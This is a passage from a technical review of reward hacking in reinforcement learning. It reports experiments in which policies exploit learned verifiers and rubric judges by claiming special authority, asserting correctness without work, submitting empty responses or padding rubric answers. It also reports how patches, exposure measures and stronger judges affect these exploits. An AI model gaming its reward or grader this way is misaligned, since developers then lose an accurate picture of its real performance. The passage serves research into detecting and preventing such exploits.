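| 0 (isolation only) | 18.3% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| 2 | 10.5% | 76.8% | 92.8% |
| 5 | 7.2% | 72.9% | 91.8% |
| 10 | 7.2% | 67.0% | 91.5% |
| 15 | 5.2% | 63.1% | 91.2% |

An attacker who could read the code of the final verifiers still succeeded in 63.1% of attempts, though published exploits rarely worked against them. Renewed search protected the verifiers better than one large repair. When Zeng and colleagues collected up to 15 attacks on each isolated verifier and then repaired it once, with the same checks on the repair, an attacker with access to the code succeeded in 83.3% of attempts.

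The first two rounds lowered that rate by 19 points and the next 13 lowered it by only 14, as one would expect if each verifier had many separate faults. If a learned verifier instead has a few shared weaknesses, attack success should drop sharply once a repair removes a shared feature, even for classes that no round has used. A slow decline would suggest either separate weaknesses or patches too narrow to reach a shared one. A sharp drop is informative only if the search is broad, unlike the earlier search that relied on disagreement between two reward models.

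### Ordinary answers in new formats

A verifier that rejects everything would pass the first two checks. The patched judges still accepted nearly all correct answers, but those answers had the same form as the correct training examples. The judges might treat a policy's answers differently, because a policy writes whole solutions.

Rejecting too many correct answers can cancel the benefit of a repair. If errors are random, the training signal is proportional to 1 − FPR − FNR, as explained earlier. Suppose a patch cuts the false-positive rate from 20% to 1% but raises the false-negative rate from 5% to 40%. The signal then falls from 0.75 to 0.59 of its full strength, so the policy would learn more slowly from the patched verifier than from the original. If the rejections depend on format, the policy will also learn to prefer the formats the verifier accepts.

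Zeng and colleagues accepted a repair only if another model call approved it, stored honest solutions still passed and a new honest attempt at the task succeeded. After the final round, honest success with Claude Opus 5 was 71.2% without these safeguards and 91.2% with them. The new attempt exposed a fault in one proposed repair, which accepted all 11 stored solutions to a task but blocked a file that the new solution needed. An equivalent test for a learned verifier would use correct answers from several models, with different lengths, notations and languages, most of them new to the developer.

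### Training a policy on the verdict

The most demanding check is to use the verifier for reinforcement learning. In Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common algorithm, the policy generates a group of responses to each question and the verifier scores them. Each response's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If the verifier accepts one response out of eight, that response has an advantage of 2.5, but if it accepts six, each has an advantage of only 0.5. Training therefore reinforces an exploit most strongly on hard questions, where it may be the only response that earns a reward.

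The developer can't tell from the reward whether the policy is improving, so they need a separate measure of quality. In one experiment in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, a policy had to explain decisions by access-control rules, citing the features of the request that mattered. The verifier checked only whether the cited features were enough to determine the decision. The policy learned to cite more features than it needed, and its reward reached 0.940 while its exact score fell from 0.731 to 0.667. Policies trained on the exact score reached 0.871 on average. There had been some warning before training, when the verifier compared prepared explanations of different quality and favoured the worse one 20.8% of the time.

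Outside such artificial tasks, the separate measure is often another judge. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes a protocol that grades the policy every 20 steps with both the training judge and a stronger judge from another model family, and tracks the gap between their scores. This doesn't detect a weakness that both judges share. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which policies trained against reasoning judges learned to write responses that fooled the stronger judge as well.

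### Which exploit a policy finds first

In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin tested whether a developer can predict the first exploit before training. They used exposure, which combines how often the policy writes a pattern with how often the judge accepts it. Multiplying exposure by the number of responses per training step gives the expected number of rewarded exploits per step.

In one run, the policy wrote 256 responses per step. About 2.13% claimed special authority for an answer, and the judge accepted this pattern 61% of the time, so the exposure was 256 × 0.0213 × 0.61 = 3.3 rewarded responses per step. Another 0.59% asserted that the answer was correct without showing any work. The judge accepted these 90% of the time, but the exposure was 256 × 0.0059 × 0.90 = 1.4. A developer who looked only at false-positive rates would have expected the unsupported assertions to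 spread first, but by step 60 the policy had adopted the claims of special authority.

The main experiment covered 14 patterns, seven judges and 36 runs of 300 steps each. The policy was Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which rarely writes these patterns on its own, so Lyu and colleagues fine-tuned it on correct answers with some replaced by the patterns. They made three starting policies this way, rotating each pattern's share of the examples so that it was 0.3% in one, 1.2% in another and 4.0% in the third. Three of the runs were controls with no added patterns. A pattern counted as exploited when the rate of wrong but accepted responses of that kind rose by at least five percentage points in two consecutive evaluations.

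Policies adopted an exploit in 12 of the 36 runs. In all 12, the first exploit adopted was the pattern with the highest exposure. It also had the highest false-positive rate in six of them, but it was the pattern the policy wrote most often in only two. No policy adopted a pattern with an exposure below about 1.9 in these runs. In six further runs, Lyu and colleagues added only two patterns, chosen so that exposure and one of its two factors predicted different exploits. The prediction from exposure was correct in all six.

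Exploits appeared in 12 runs on hard problems, of which the original policy solved about 17%, and in no runs on easy problems. A repaired verifier could therefore pass a test on easy problems and fail on harder ones. Ordinary accuracy also did not predict which verifiers would be exploited. When two related judges were used to train the same three starting policies on hard problems, the more accurate judge led to exploits in all three runs and the less accurate judge in only one.

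### Blocking one pattern

To simulate a patch, Lyu and colleagues repeated four runs with a rule that rejected one pattern. Before training, they recorded which exploit they expected each policy to adopt. All four policies still adopted an exploit. Predictions based on exposure were correct in three cases, while those based on the false-positive rate alone were correct in none.

A new exploit replaced the blocked one in only two of the four runs. In the other two, the rule blocked the pattern with the highest false-positive rate, but the policy had not been using that pattern and adopted the same exploit as before. In the two runs where the rule blocked the exploit that the policy had adopted earlier, the new exploit took hold only 10 and 20 steps later than the original had. Exposure predicted one of these two new exploits. In the other run, the judge accepted the predicted pattern 30% of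 the time, barely above its 26% acceptance rate for the policy's responses overall. The predicted pattern therefore had almost no advantage, and the pattern that ranked third by exposure spread instead.

A patch can therefore block the exploit that looks worst without protecting the training run. Even patching the exploit with the most exposure may gain little time if another pattern has nearly as much. After each patch, the developer should remeasure the exposure of every remaining pattern.

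However, a successor can appear whether or not the two exploits share a weakness. The rule left the judge unchanged, and exposure, which is calculated from two rates, predicts the successor whatever caused either exploit. Policies also switch exploits without a patch. In each of five runs with no blocking rule, a second pattern took hold after the first, and the judge accepted the second more often than the first.

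To learn about the cause, the developer has to repair the judge and measure how the repair affects other patterns. In a hypothetical example, three patterns have exposures of 4, 3 and 2.5, and a repair aimed at the first cuts its false-positive rate by 80%. If the three share a weakness and the repair removes it, their exposures might fall to 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5, too low for any to take hold under the conditions of the study. If they have separate causes, the exposures become 0.8, 3 and 2.5, and the policy will probably adopt the second pattern. If the developer instead used a rule to block the first pattern, the policy would move to the same next pattern in both cases.

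### Reinforcement learning against a patched judge

Li and colleagues trained a policy, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, against the judge Qwen3-30B before and after patching the judge. In each run, the policy wrote 8,000 responses over 500 steps. They counted a run as collapsed if the judge accepted at least 200 wrong responses.

| Result | MATH, unpatched | MATH, patched | Grade-school problems, unpatched | Grade-school problems, patched |
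|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsed runs | 5 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Median wrong responses accepted per run | 168 | 40 | 86 | 17 |
| Share of responses that were correct | 15.4% | 19.0% | 6.2% | 12.8% |

The patch helped, and the higher share of correct responses suggests that the judge had not become too strict for the policy to learn from. This share is approximate, because Li and colleagues checked only whether the reference answer appeared in the response. Two of the ten patched runs on MATH still went wrong in another way. Their responses shrank to fewer than 30 words on average, although the judge rewarded few wrong ones.

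The result on empty responses is the most interesting one for the common-root hypothesis. Across both problem sets, the unpatched judge accepted 11,594 empty responses, 88% of its false positives, while the patched judge accepted 74. Li and colleagues report that their training pool did not include this exploit and conclude that the patch generalised. One patched run on grade-school problems ended with responses averaging about zero words, yet the judge accepted only 68 wrong responses in the whole run. The patched judge therefore seems to have received empty responses and rejected them.

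Training on the exploits in the pool also fixed the empty response, as it would if both rely on the same weakness. But the fix may instead have come from the empty response's similarity to the training data. Many of the training exploits were short texts with no answer, and some in the wider collection consist only of blank characters or punctuation. The answers to other problems in the training mix could also have taught the judge to look for a final answer and compare it with the reference. In the Master-RM experiment, ordinary graded examples alone had produced most of the improvement.

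The result is therefore good evidence that a patch can stop an exploit that nobody listed, but only moderate evidence that the listed exploits share its cause. The experiment again lacks a control judge trained on the ordinary examples alone. If that judge also rejected empty responses, the exploits in the pool would have had little to do with the improvement. The large counts also overstate the evidence. A single unpatched run produced 5,629 of the false positives, and its responses had shrunk to nothing by the end, so the sample is better treated as 20 runs per judge than as thousands of responses.

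### What a small policy can miss

A policy with 0.5 billion parameters solves few of these problems, so it has more to gain from exploits than a capable policy. Three runs on MATH with a 7-billion-parameter policy and the unpatched judge had 96, 164 and 191 false positives, all below the threshold for collapse. Li and colleagues do not report the same runs with the patched judge. A larger policy might also write subtler exploits that a small one never produces.

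The other judges in the study show how poorly results on a list can predict what happens in training.

| Judge | Problems on which at least one listed exploit works | Collapsed runs with the 0.5B policy |
|---|---|---|
| General-Verifier | 0–4%, depending on the problem set | 5 of 5 |
| Omni-Judge, unpatched | 49–99.8%, depending on the problem set | None |

General-Verifier resisted the listed exploits, but when a response was cut off or had no answer, the verifier sometimes supplied an answer in its own reasoning and accepted the response. About half of the policy's outputs became false positives. Omni-Judge was vulnerable to the listed exploits, but mostly to special markers that the small policy never wrote. Because the unpatched Omni-Judge did not collapse, Li and colleagues could not use reinforcement learning to test whether class-balanced training was better than plain training.

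A training run without an exploit is therefore weak evidence that the verifier is sound. Lyu and colleagues ran one policy without added patterns against a judge that accepts two of the 14 patterns on more than 60% of problems. Only 5 of the policy's 76,800 responses matched any of the patterns, and the policy adopted none of them.

A developer can make the test more sensitive by fine-tuning the policy so that a small share of its outputs are exploits from classes that the repair did not use. The developer can also check that the test detects a weakness planted on purpose, because if the policy doesn't find that one, its failure to find others is weak evidence that none exist. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents a testbed for this kind of experiment, which plants chosen biases in a judge.

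### Failures that the rubric leaves out

Even a verifier that makes no mistakes can reward bad responses if its instructions are incomplete. For open-ended questions, developers often use a rubric, a list of criteria written for one prompt. The verifier checks which criteria a response meets, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met.

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained policies on medical and science questions with either a weak verifier, GPT-4o-mini, or a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three frontier models graded the same responses. At regular intervals, the researchers measured the share of criteria newly marked as met by the training verifier that all three panel members rejected. On medical questions, this share rose from 39% to 65% with the weak verifier but stayed between 15% and 21% with the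 stronger one.

The weak verifier made about seven times as many of these errors, but both verifiers made similar kinds in nearly the same proportions. They gave credit when a response met only part of a criterion, left the required point unstated, or said something only related to it. The errors may come from the difficulty of checking rubrics rather than from blind spots in one model. However, the categories are based on a language model's descriptions of the errors, so they don't establish that the verifiers share internal features.

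The stronger verifier did not solve the whole problem. Gupta and Joshi report that judges using the rubric preferred the trained policy's responses, but judges who did not see it preferred the original model's on 78.4% of prompts. The trained policy's responses were more complete but less accurate, concise and relevant. Every criterion in these datasets had a positive weight, so a policy could raise its score by adding content and was not directly penalized for false or irrelevant claims. Mahmoud and colleagues suspect that this caused the decline, although their evidence is correlational.

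Suppose a rubric has ten equally weighted criteria, each met if the response mentions a particular point. A response that mentions all ten points but makes three false claims gets a reward of 1.0, while an accurate response that mentions eight gets 0.8. A verifier that applied the rubric perfectly would give these same rewards, so removing a feature from the verifier can't correct the ranking. The developer has to change the rubric, for example by adding a criterion that penalises false claims. To detect this failure, the policy check should include graders who compare the trained policy with its starting model without seeing the rubric.
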